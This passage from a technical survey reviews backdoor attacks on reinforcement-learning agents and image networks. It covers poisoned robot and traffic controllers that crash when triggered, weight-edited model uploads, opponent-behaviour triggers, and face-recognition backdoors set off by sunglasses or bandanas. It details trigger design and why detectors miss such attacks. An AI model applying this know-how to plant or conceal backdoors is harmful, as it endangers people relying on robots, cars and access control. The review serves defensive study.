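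For the real robots, Rathbun and colleagues published videos and plots of the robots' speeds from two runs of each task, with and without the trigger. They do not report the number of trials or a success rate.

In the Intersection videos, the robot waits for the other one to clear the junction when no plus sign is in view. When the plus sign is in view, it begins to stop, then drives on and hits the other robot. The plots also show the first robot accelerating and hardly ever turning. The Fetch robot carries the ball slowly towards the table without the trigger, but with it, the robot immediately spins left, runs into a wall and drops the ball.

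The videos show that a backdoor learned entirely in simulation can work on a real robot with a real object as the trigger, but not how often it works or whether it would work in a room that didn't closely resemble the simulated one. The experiment also had no control in which an unpoisoned robot was shown the foam plus sign. An unfamiliar object in front of a depth camera might disturb any policy. The missing control matters more for Intersection, because the robot also drives forward when it crosses normally. The Waiter result is harder to explain without the backdoor, because the task doesn't require spinning left at full speed and agents poisoned by TrojDRL almost never did so in simulation.

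### Success rates from a physical robot

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a TurtleBot3 could learn to turn, stop or drive at an obstacle when it saw a small printed patch on the floor, and gives measured success rates. It appeared a month before Rathbun and colleagues described their robots as the first, to their knowledge, on which anyone had triggered a backdoor learned through reinforcement learning.

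Huang and colleagues used a robot with a colour camera and a lidar. An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but can't control the lidar readings, so the same patch reaches the policy with different readings each time the robot approaches. To deal with this, they trained on a family of patches produced by an image generator. They inserted the patches into the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, reasoning that these steps influence the policy most. They did all the training in the Gazebo simulator, then printed a patch and tested the policies on the real robot.

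| Attack | Reached the goal, no patch (PPO) | Target behaviour, with patch (PPO) | Reached the goal, no patch (TRPO) | Target behaviour, with patch (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

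TRPO is an older algorithm similar to PPO. SleeperNets often reaches 100% in simulation with no limit on its rewards but reached only 12% to 21% here, so simulated success rates should not be read as predictions about hardware. Daze's 92% to 93% might also fall in the same way. However, Huang and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves and had an interest in showing a large gap between those attacks and Daze.

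Their attacker is also more powerful than they suggest. Their method adds a second training objective to the usual PPO one, which trains the policy directly to produce the target behaviour on the patched images. They describe an attacker who can only patch a small share of the training images and can't change the rewards, but such an attacker couldn't add a training objective. Daze's attacker has less access, since the victim's learning algorithm runs unaltered.

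### Other ways in through the supply chain

Developers of agents are likely to download several things, including simulators. Vyas and colleagues examine two others, a software component and a finished model.

The component attack is TrojanentRL, the tampered rollout buffer described earlier. The altered code checks for white pixels in the corner of the image and changes rewards and observations when it finds them. Across six Atari games, its success rate was 97% to 100% on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% on Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. Those three games offer four to six actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action about 17% to 25% of the time. TrojDRL's success rates were within seven percentage points of TrojanentRL's in every game, as expected, since both attacks change rewards in similar ways. However, two other groups had earlier measured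 99% or more for TrojDRL on Breakout, while Vyas and colleagues measured 27%, possibly because their settings suited this kind of attack badly.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, happens after training. The attacker takes a trained model from a public repository, changes some of its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. This requires no training data and takes only minutes of computing.

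The edit turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch. The attacker makes the first neuron respond only to a small region of the image, then works out which pattern in that region would activate it most. Each pixel in this pattern is as bright as possible where the neuron's existing weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is not. The attacker then adjusts the neuron so that only something very close to this pattern activates it. The chosen neurons in later layers amplify the signal and suppress every action except the target.

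When the pattern is absent, the switch stays off and the model behaves as if it lacked those few neurons. For a network with one hidden layer, Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can reduce performance. The limit is low if the neurons mattered little before the edit. In their tests on six games, the edited models took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, they kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance, with the largest losses on Q*bert and Seaquest.

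InfrectroRL would be harder than Daze to use with a physical trigger. The model's weights largely determine the trigger pattern, so the attacker can't pick a convenient object. The switch also depends on pixels in particular places, but a real object moves around the image as the robot approaches it. Vyas and colleagues tested only digital patterns in games.

InfrectroRL exists only in the edited weights, so retraining from scratch removes it. Daze, like TrojanentRL, should come back if the victim retrains with the same tampered software.

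The third-party policy in *Fox in the Henhouse* is another such download, and it plants its backdoor using only actions that the environment allows. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's return by 80%.

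## Triggers made of other agents' behaviour

In some backdoors, the trigger is something that another player, driver or customer does, rather than an object such as a foam plus sign hung where a robot will see it. The person who sets off such a backdoor needs no access to the victim's sensors or software, but planting it usually still requires control of the victim's training.

### An opponent who stands still

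In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in agents that play physical games against one opponent. In their threat model, the attacker is a developer who trains an agent for a customer or offers it for download. Any opponent who knows the trigger can then cause the agent to start losing by making the right moves.

The developer builds the agent in four steps:

1. Train an agent to lose quickly, by reversing its reward and adding a penalty for every step the game goes on.
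2. Write a program that plays like a normal, winning agent until the opponent shows the trigger, then plays like the losing one.
3. Record many games between this program and an opponent that sometimes shows the trigger.
4. Train a single neural network to copy the program's moves in those games.

The developer can't deliver the program from step 2, because a customer who read the code would see the switch. The recorded games don't include the switch's setting, so the network has to learn to recognise the trigger from what the agent observed. Step 4 is ordinary supervised learning, with the program's move as the label. BackdooRL is closer to BadNets than the reward-based attacks are, because the network learns from examples that pair the trigger with bad answers.

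The network also needs a memory, because the opponent shows the trigger only briefly and losing takes much longer. Without one, the agent would go back to playing well as soon as the opponent started moving again. Wang, Javed and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier steps. That memory fades, so the agent has to lose before it forgets the trigger. Doing nothing can be a slow way to lose, because a motionless agent may block its opponent's path. The agents from step 1 lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than agents that did nothing.

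The four games used simulated bodies, either a humanoid with 17 joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8. In Run to Goal, two agents race in opposite directions. In You Shall Not Pass, one tries to get past the other, and in Sumo, each tries to knock the other over. The trigger was the opponent briefly standing still. The remaining games in each column were draws.

| Game | Wins: no backdoor | Wins: backdoor, no trigger | Wins: backdoor, trigger | Losses: backdoor, no trigger | Losses: backdoor, trigger |
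|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. It made the victim lose more often in only three games, although Wang, Javed and colleagues say that it increased the victim's losses. In the humanoid race, the victim's losses fell from 52% to 21% and most matches ended in a draw, so the opponent won less often by using the trigger than by playing normally.

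The experiments do not test a clean agent against an opponent that stands still, which would be a useful control. Such an opponent ought to be easy to beat, but strange behaviour by an opponent can defeat even agents that have no backdoor, so some of the fall in win rate might not be due to the backdoor.

Longer triggers worked better. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 28% of games after a 5-step pause and none of 1,000 games after a 30-step pause. But the victim's games usually lasted 40 to 100 steps, so a 30-step pause took up a large part of the game. Wang, Javed and colleagues say people couldn't detect the trigger by eye in any experiment, but they don't report showing the games to observers.

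They also tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the victims on 1,000 normal games. With the trigger present, the win rate rose from 24% to 39% in the ant race, from 17% to 24% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 11% to 23% in Sumo, but fell from 10% to 5% in the humanoid race. Further retraining changed these figures by only about one percentage point, probably because normal games seldom contain the trigger and so do little to change how the network responds to it.

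### A car that slows down at the right moment

On a ring road full of human drivers, stop-and-go waves can form without an accident. A single self-driving car can smooth them out by controlling its speed. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) put a backdoor in a controller trained to do this. The trigger is a combination of the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the distance between them. A malicious driver in front can produce it by slowing down.

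To plant the backdoor, the researchers retrained the controller on 80,000 ordinary observations paired with the clean controller's responses and 800 triggered observations paired with harmful accelerations. This is the same method as BadNets, except that the poisoned examples are paired with accelerations instead of labels.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues chose the trigger values in stages. The values had to be physically possible, so no car could exceed its maximum speed or overlap another. They also had to describe a situation where the wrong response would do damage, such as when a car is closely following a slower one. Finally, they had to resemble normal traffic. The researchers checked this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset while allowing for how the quantities vary together. About 99% of the genuine data lay within a distance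 of 26.98. The centre of the congestion trigger was at 15.48 and that of the crash trigger at 8.8.

This last check makes the trigger hard to spot in the training data, but if anything it also makes the trigger more common, because normal traffic can produce the same values.

The table shows one simulated attack of each type.

| Attack | Car's speed | Speed of car ahead | Distance | Clean controller | Backdoored controller |
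|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | Accelerates at 0.18 m/s² | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² |
| Crash, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.78 m/s² |
| Crash, two lanes | 3.80 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 2.08 m | Brakes at 0.98 m/s² | Accelerates at 0.09 m/s² |

In the congestion attack, a second trigger five seconds after the first made the car speed up again. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds after the first trigger, and some cars stopped completely. In the crash attacks, the car hit the one in front within a second. The single-lane version worked from all 20 random starting conditions. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues call this an insurance attack because many countries always blame the driver behind.

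These experiments ran in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where a formula controls the simulated human drivers. A real car would have to estimate speeds and distances with imperfect sensors. At a distance of two metres, a small measurement error could activate the backdoor or prevent it from activating.

### One observation or several

The traffic trigger fits into a single observation, so a controller without memory can respond to it. Suppose instead that the toy car's trigger is the car ahead braking twice in quick succession. No single camera image shows this, so the toy car would need to remember the first braking, and an inspector checking the images one at a time would see only ordinary driving.

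Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested triggers of this type on a simulated cloud service where an agent assigns jobs to ten virtual machines. Each trigger is a set of rules about the differences between four to six successive jobs. For example, four jobs of 157.8, 155, 250 and 232 million instructions would satisfy one such trigger. Jobs average 200 million instructions with a standard deviation of 20 million, so each of these sizes is a little unusual on its own but not suspicious.

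The attack planted the backdoor by replacing each reward r with 1 − r for three to seven steps after the trigger. The agent, which used an LSTM for memory, learned to assign jobs badly for that long and then return to normal. On average, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time and the agent kept 97.8% of its normal performance. But any drop in performance after the trigger counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the agent take a particular target action.

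The imagined attacker is a customer who activates the backdoor by sending a particular series of jobs. On a busy service, another customer's job could arrive in the middle of the series and break the pattern. The experiments avoided this problem by writing the trigger directly into the series of jobs.

### One bad teammate, and an opponent who loses on purpose

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attacks a whole team through a backdoor in one member. The main tests used battles from the video game StarCraft. The trigger is an enemy unit moving back and forth for four or five steps, at set distances from the backdoored unit. The backdoored unit then leaves the fight and wanders in view of its teammates, drawing some of them into bad positions.

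The attacker retrains one member of a trained team and leaves the others unchanged. After the trigger, this member earns rewards for bringing its teammates closer to the worst situation in a set of recorded games and for making their next actions differ from those they would otherwise have taken. Across three maps and three learning algorithms, clean teams won 95% to 98% of battles. Teams with a backdoored member won 91% to 96% without the trigger and 0% to 18% with it. The trigger, a few steps of enemy movement, would be unlikely to cause such a large drop by itself.

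BackdooRL and BLAST both require the attacker to train the victim's network, but in *Fox in the Henhouse* the attacker supplies only an opponent for the victim to practise against. This opponent normally plays to win, but occasionally it makes the trigger moves and infers the victim's response from how the game changes. If the victim responds with the target action, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then plays to win again.

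The victim therefore learns that the target action is rewarded after the trigger, which is true during training. Nobody has falsified an observation, action or reward, so the attack is very different from a data-poisoning trojan, even though its effect on the victim is similar. The attack depends on the victim trying the target action by chance, which would happen less often if the target were a long series of moves. After training, any other opponent who knows the trigger can use it and then play to win.

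### Setting off the backdoor by accident

Triggers made of other agents' behaviour can occur by chance, since opponents sometimes stand still and cars sometimes slow down, whereas a 6×6 checkerboard is unlikely to appear in front of a robot by accident. Accidental activation lowers the agent's benign return and may expose the backdoor. On a road, it could also injure people whom the attacker did not mean to harm.

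None of the papers on BackdooRL, Stop-and-Go, the cloud scheduler or BLAST reports how often the trigger occurs by chance. In Sumo, the backdoored agent won 28% of games against normal opponents, compared with 36% for a clean agent. Some of those opponents may have paused long enough to set off the backdoor, but the lower win rate could also come from the network copying the winning player imperfectly.

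The backdoored traffic controller did better. In three 400-second simulated runs on a ring road without a deliberate trigger, its total reward averaged 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller. Frequent misfires would probably have lowered it further. But the runs total only 20 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how the controller would behave over years of driving among pedestrians, lorries and careless drivers.

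If the cloud scheduler's job sizes are independent and follow the published distribution, roughly one in 70 million series of four jobs would satisfy the trigger described above. At 30 jobs a second, that would happen about once a month.

The true rate could be higher because a neural network may respond to values close to the trigger as well as exact matches. In the two-lane crash, the trigger values in training were centred on speeds of 4.49 and 2.37 m/s and a distance of 2.56 m. The backdoor still caused a crash when the speeds were 3.80 and 1.81 m/s and the distance was 2.08 m. This tolerance helps a malicious driver who can't reproduce the exact values, but it also makes accidental activation more likely.

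A longer or stranger sequence would reduce the risk but make the attack harder to carry out. The agent would have to remember more, the person performing the sequence would have more chances to get it wrong, and bystanders would be more likely to notice.

### Searching for a pattern of behaviour

An engineer who tests an agent against ordinary opponents may never see the trigger. Trying every possible sequence of opponent actions soon becomes impractical. Six possible actions per step give 7,776 five-step sequences, and in BLAST the enemy must also be in the right position at each step. A humanoid opponent with 17 joints has too many possible movements to list.

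Looking for unusual data may not help either. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues tried activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for differences between triggered and normal inputs inside the network. Neither method could separate the traffic triggers from genuine observations. Fang and colleagues got the same result with their attack, BLAST. They also tried BIRD, a detector designed for reinforcement learning, which found the backdoor in only two of nine teams. BIRD looks for a sharp fall in reward while a suspected trigger is present, but BLAST's harmful behaviour begins after the trigger has ended. Both groups were testing their own attacks, so they had little reason to adapt the detectors.

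A defender who can run the game can also search for opponent behaviour that makes the agent fail. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) does this for attacks like BackdooRL and reports separating every backdoored agent from the clean ones in its tests. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to look for triggers made of an opponent's actions. Both need an environment where the defender controls the other player. For a self-driving car, that means a simulator with drivers realistic enough to produce the trigger.

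## Face recognition with worn objects as triggers

A pair of sunglasses is a much simpler trigger than a sequence of manoeuvres, because the attacker only has to put them on. Gu and colleagues used one photograph to test their stop-sign backdoor on a real sticker. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers to find out which everyday objects work as triggers on faces. They published a revised version in 2021 as *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*.

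The attack uses the BadNets method, with one target person's name as the wrong label, but the attacker does not control how the victim trains the network. The triggers were also real objects that the volunteers wore when they were photographed.

### Seven objects on ten faces

The seven objects were coloured dot stickers, a white sticker, sunglasses, a bandana, two small face tattoos (one an outline, one filled in) and clip-on earrings. The earrings came in three designs, so there are nine triggers in the 2020 version. For the main experiment, each volunteer posed for 40 photographs without a trigger and 144 with one, or about 16 per design. Lighting, clothes and accessories varied in the other 1,365 photographs.

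Ten people are too few to train a face recognition network from scratch, so Wenger and colleagues started with VGGFace, a network already trained to recognise faces. They gave it a new last layer to distinguish between the ten volunteers and retrained only the final two layers. They also flipped, shifted and slightly rotated the training pictures, as developers with little data often do. They trained on 80% of the clean photographs and added enough photographs with triggers to make up 30% of the training set. They trained one network with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results over the ten networks. The 2021 version used three architectures: VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet.

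In a harder test, they added clean photographs of 65 public figures, which the attacker couldn't alter. The table gives attack success in both tests and the accuracy of the 75-person network on clean photographs of the volunteers.

| Object | Success, 10 people | Success, 75 people | Clean accuracy, 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana | over 95% | 97.7% ± 2.9 | 99.0% |
| Sunglasses | over 95% | 91.2% ± 8.5 | 98.8% |
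| White sticker | over 95% | 72.9% ± 11.5 | 96.3% |
| Tattoo, outline | at least 97% | 95.7% ± 2.7 | 94.4% |
| Tattoo, filled in | at least 97% | 91.7% ± 6.7 | 97.8% |
| Coloured dots | at least 97% | 84.3% ± 2.8 | 95.8% |
| Yellow earrings | about 70% | 64.4% ± 12.1 | 82.7% |
| Sparkly earrings | about 70% | 63.7% ± 4.8 | 79.8% |
| Black earrings | about 70% | 51.2% ± 6.5 | 91.2% |

An unpoisoned network trained on ten people recognised every clean test photograph. After poisoning, accuracy stayed above 97% with the bandana, sunglasses or white sticker as the trigger. It was at least 94% with the dots or tattoos, but fell by about 10 points with earrings. The earrings also needed the full 30% share of poisoned pictures and carefully chosen training settings, while the other objects worked just as well at 10%.

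In the 75-person test, the earrings lowered accuracy almost entirely for the volunteers. Accuracy on the public figures was 96% to 97% for every trigger, so a user who checked only the overall average could have missed the problem.

These results show what an attacker can achieve under good conditions. Wenger and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each object in the ten-person test, but a real attacker has to accept whatever settings the victim chooses. They did not do this search in the 75-person test, which may be one reason the sticker and the dots did worse there.

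The test sets were also small. If the 144 photographs were spread evenly over the nine designs, there were 160 of each object. Reaching a 30% share takes about 137 of those, which leaves roughly 23 for testing. The people in the test photographs also appeared in the poisoned ones, so the figures are weak evidence of whether a stranger wearing the same sunglasses would be taken for the target.

In later tests in the 2021 version, attacks using sunglasses or the bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time in networks that had to tell up to 500 people apart. Wenger and colleagues also used a phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new location. After standard software cropped the faces, the attack succeeded on 95% of the resulting stills. In a small test outside face recognition, attacks using a yellow smiley sticker on objects such as mugs and laptops succeeded about 90% of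 the time once more than 5% of the training pictures were poisoned.

### Why the earrings failed

Earrings would suit an attacker well because nobody finds them suspicious. Wenger and colleagues tested three explanations for their poor results.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four other starting networks, and earrings did poorly in all of them. This suggests that the problem was not just that the first network was unusually bad at noticing earrings.

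Hair or cheekbones might have hidden the earrings in some pictures. To test this, they edited identical, fully visible earrings onto every photograph. The attack's success rate dropped to 41%, so inconsistent visibility wasn't the cause.

The explanation that held up was that an object's position affected how well it worked as a trigger. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's output highlighted the middle of the face, even when the trigger was an earring. Wenger and colleagues then edited the photographs to move the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana to the neck, and retrained the networks.

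| Network | Object | Success, on face | Success, off face | Clean accuracy, on face | Clean accuracy, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Earrings | 93% | 71% | 100% | 94% |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 99% | 68% | 100% | 95% |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 96% | 75% | 99% | 94% |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
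| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

On VGG16, the choice of trigger object makes little difference. All three objects work when worn on the face and are 21 to 31 points less effective when worn off it. The network has learned to tell people apart by their eyes, noses and mouths, so it relies little on anything beside the head, and retraining only its last layers does little to change that.

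Wenger and colleagues report similar conclusions for the other two networks, but the results are less clear-cut than they suggest. On DenseNet, off-face triggers still succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, while clean accuracy collapsed. The published table may contain a mistake, because swapping the two off-face figures in four of the six rows would reproduce the VGG16 pattern. If the figures are right, an off-face trigger can still work, but a user would probably reject the resulting network.

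Wenger and colleagues offer a good explanation for the loss of accuracy. A network that can't detect the earrings still has to fit the poisoned pictures, so it learns to associate some facial features of the people in them with the target. It then labels clean photographs showing those features as the target. This would also raise the measured success rate, even if the trigger had no effect.

The finding restricts the attacker's choice, because objects that sit in the middle of a face are mostly conspicuous. Sunglasses are the obvious exception.

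### Editing the poison, wearing the trigger

Photographing many people in the same sunglasses takes time, and the attacker may have no access to the people in the victim's training set. It would be easier to edit the sunglasses onto existing photographs and wear the real pair later.

Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out, and pasted them onto clean pictures of the volunteers. They found that the real objects set off the resulting backdoors, and concluded that edited pictures can stand in for real ones during training. Gu and colleagues' earlier result with a Post-it had suggested the same.

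An earlier experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2017, had mixed results. According to Wenger and colleagues, poisoning with real photographs alone gave success rates as low as 60% for sunglasses and 20% for eyeglasses, and the attack became reliable only when Chen's team added digitally edited pictures. Editing can therefore make an attack more reliable as well as save effort, but it can't make a badly placed trigger work, as the pasted earrings showed.

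### Light, blur, compression and noise

To test the triggers on poor-quality images, Wenger and colleagues digitally altered the test photographs and left the trained networks unchanged. They excluded the earrings, which had already failed as a trigger on good-quality photographs.

Varying the brightness across nine levels, from very dark to very bright, barely changed attack success or clean accuracy. An unpoisoned network was just as stable, so the starting network had probably already learned to handle changes in light.

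Blur and heavy JPEG compression reduced both clean accuracy and attack success, but clean accuracy usually fell further. Random noise of the kind a cheap camera produces reduced attack success more than clean accuracy, especially with the tattoos and the white sticker. The bandana, one of the largest objects, remained effective under all three distortions.

The 2020 version of the study concludes that most of the triggers except the bandana would probably fail in realistic conditions unless the system rejected poor images, but the 2021 version reports that attack success stayed high for most triggers even when image damage noticeably lowered the network's accuracy. The later version used newly trained starting networks, which may explain the difference. Both versions used editing software to damage the images, so neither shows how the triggers work with a bad camera in poor light.

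### Other people's hats

A backdoor triggered by a bandana may also respond to other things people wear on their heads. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. In networks trained with the bandana trigger, more than half of these accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. A victim would very likely notice these false activations during testing.

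When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, other objects initially set off the backdoor much less often. The 26 accessories did so about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. But three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the networks had learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the networks, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

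An attacker can use the same effect deliberately. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five different bandanas to the training data, accidental activations fell sharply, though not to zero. To do this, the attacker has to contribute correctly labelled photographs as well as mislabelled ones.

With only ten people in the experiment, three pairs of eyeglasses were enough to change the result completely. A database of thousands of faces would include many people wearing glasses and hats, so accidental activation might be less of a problem, but the backdoor might also be harder to plant. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

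### Training for distance and angle

The volunteers in the main experiment looked straight into the camera in good light, unlike a person walking past a door camera. Pasquini and Böhme (2020) pointed out in *Trembling triggers* that earlier attacks on face recognition had used identical triggers in training and testing, so nobody knew how well a backdoor would respond to an approximate copy.

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, tried to solve this by varying the trigger during training. In each training round, every poisoned picture has a 50% chance of staying as it is. Otherwise, the attacker's code changes it in ways that imitate a real camera:

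- It enlarges or shrinks the picture to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, to imitate distance.
- It tilts the picture sideways or up and down by up to 90 degrees, to imitate a turned head.
- It rotates the picture within its own plane.
- It changes the brightness and adds random noise.

Because the trigger looks slightly different each time it appears, the network has to learn features common to all the versions rather than one exact arrangement of pixels.

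Xue and colleagues trained VGGFace to recognise 100 people from YouTube videos, using 100 training pictures of each. The triggers were a 6 cm black square stuck to the attacker's forehead or chin, a black triangle, and black-framed glasses. They then photographed the attacker facing the camera in a simple scene, and under varied physical conditions in a complex one. The table gives average success over five target people.

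| Trigger | Simple scene, ordinary training | Simple scene, varied trigger | Complex scene, ordinary training | Complex scene, varied trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

The ordinary backdoors worked well in the simple scene and almost never in the complex one, so a success rate measured on frontal portraits is a poor predictor of how an attack would perform at a door camera. Adding more poisoned pictures didn't help much. With 50 of them, or 0.5% of the training set, one of the ordinary backdoors had a success rate of only 15% in the complex scene, compared with 90% for its counterpart with a varied trigger.

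Each setting used only 20 photographs, but the gap between about 10% and about 80% is too large for the small sample to matter. The more serious limitations are that Xue and colleagues don't report how far away the attacker stood or how far the head was turned, and didn't test the five changes separately. Tilting a flat picture doesn't reveal the side of a face, so the method probably has limits at sharp angles.

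As implemented, the attack also requires control of the training process. Xue and colleagues present it as data poisoning, but the code changes the poisoned pictures afresh in every training round. Someone who could only contribute pictures might instead add photographs taken from many angles, though this would require a higher poisoning rate. The victim may also apply some of the same changes, since ordinary training often includes random rotations and shifts, as it did in Wenger and colleagues' experiments.

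### Triggers already in the picture

Taking thousands of photographs by hand is slow, both for attackers and for researchers who want to study physical triggers. For pictures of objects, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using large public collections, which already contain many photographs of two objects together. If someone changes the label from "table" to "chair" on every picture of a table with a pencil on it, without editing the pictures themselves, a network trained on the result should learn to associate pencils with the label "chair".

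The difficulty is finding objects that appear often enough, and with enough different things, to serve as triggers. The method treats the collection as a network of connections and works in three stages:

1. Make each kind of object a point, and join two points if the objects appear together in enough pictures. The number of shared pictures is the strength of the link.
2. Look for the most central points. One measure simply counts links. Another, called betweenness, counts how often a point lies on the shortest route between two others. A central object appears alongside many kinds of things, so it is a good candidate for a trigger.
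3. Among the objects linked to the trigger, choose a large group that rarely appear with one another. Otherwise the network might learn to associate the wrong object with the target label.

Finding the largest possible group in the third stage is a famously hard problem for computers, so Wenger and colleagues used an approximate method.

They applied this to ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures, and Open Images, with 1.7 million. The candidate triggers included jeans, wheels and chairs in Open Images, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet. Jeans appeared often enough with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards to poison all four categories.

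The next table gives average results for networks, mostly ten-class classifiers, trained with 20% of the images relabelled. The middle row gives results without the third stage.

| | Open Images: clean accuracy | Open Images: success | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Central trigger, any linked objects | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
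| Central trigger, separated objects | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

The relabelled pictures plant a weaker backdoor than worn sunglasses do, and they lower clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points. The third stage clearly helps on Open Images. On ImageNet, it improves clean accuracy but lowers attack success by 13 points. ImageNet labels only one object per picture, so the researchers had to rely on another network's guesses about the rest, which may have made the groups noisier.

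The attack's success rate depended somewhat on the architecture. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, it ranged from 61% on the Inception network to 75% on ResNet50. With ten unpoisoned categories added, the rate was 63%.

Wenger and colleagues intended the method mainly as a source of test data for people working on defences. An attacker using it would face some obstacles that the experiments avoid. The experiments used small training sets in which no clean picture contained the trigger. In the full collection, any correctly labelled picture of a guitar beside a pair of jeans would teach the network to ignore the jeans, as the extra bandanas did, so the attacker would have to relabel nearly all such pictures. Wenger and colleagues also excluded triggers such as hands and eyes because these turn up in pictures by accident, but jeans can too.

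### Poison with correct labels

Every attack so far in this section leaves photographs with wrong names in the training set, which a careful inspector could find. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, removed both the wrong names and the visible trigger. They followed the design of the seven-object study, using their own ten volunteers, seven accessories and 21,238 photographs.

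The attacker wants a face recognition system to mistake one particular person, such as an employee, for another, such as the chief executive, when the employee wears sunglasses. The attacker takes correctly labelled photographs of the executive without sunglasses and changes each pixel very slightly. The attacker uses a computer search to find changes that make training on these photographs push the network's weights in the same direction as training on photographs of the employee in sunglasses labelled "executive" would.

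The best version of the attack succeeded 85% to 99% of the time across five pairs of people when it altered 5% of the target person's photographs, with changes of up to 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. With changes half as large, it worked on one pair but succeeded only 0% to 23% of the time on the other four. The attacker also needs to know the architecture of the victim's network. On photographs of cats with a tennis ball, the success rate never exceeded 37%, probably because a ball hides much less of a cat than sunglasses hide of a face.

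One pair of volunteers was unusually easy to attack. An unpoisoned network already mistook the first person in sunglasses for the second about 26% of the time, possibly because the second person's eyeglasses looked similar. This comparison shows that the backdoor was not responsible for all of the attack's success on this pair. Like Wenger and colleagues, Dao and colleagues also found that other people and objects accidentally activated the backdoor.

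Their ten volunteers were nine men and one woman, all Asian. Both studies found sunglasses effective, which gives the original result some support, but together they cover only twenty people, far too few to show whether these attacks work equally well across ages, skin tones or face shapes.

### From a list of names to a working system

The networks in all these face experiments choose from a fixed list of people. Most real systems use open-set recognition instead, because a company can't retrain its network whenever it hires somebody. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two photographs of the same person give similar numbers. The system stores an embedding for each person who enrols, and later accepts anyone whose embedding is close enough to a stored one. The attacker can't simply train the network to give a particular name when it sees the trigger,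 because the network outputs embeddings rather than names.

Recent work suggests that open-set recognition considerably limits the earlier findings. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors designed for a fixed list of identities work in simple classification but perform poorly in open-set systems. They got better results with both physical and digital triggers by changing the training objective, but an attacker who can do that has far more access than one who contributes a few photographs.

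Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found an attack that works with poisoned data alone if the attacker has an accomplice. The poisoned network gives similar embeddings to all faces that carry the trigger. The accomplice enrols while wearing it, and from then on anyone else wearing it matches the accomplice's record. The trigger doesn't have to imitate any particular person, which probably makes this backdoor easier to plant. But the accomplice must get through enrolment with the object on.

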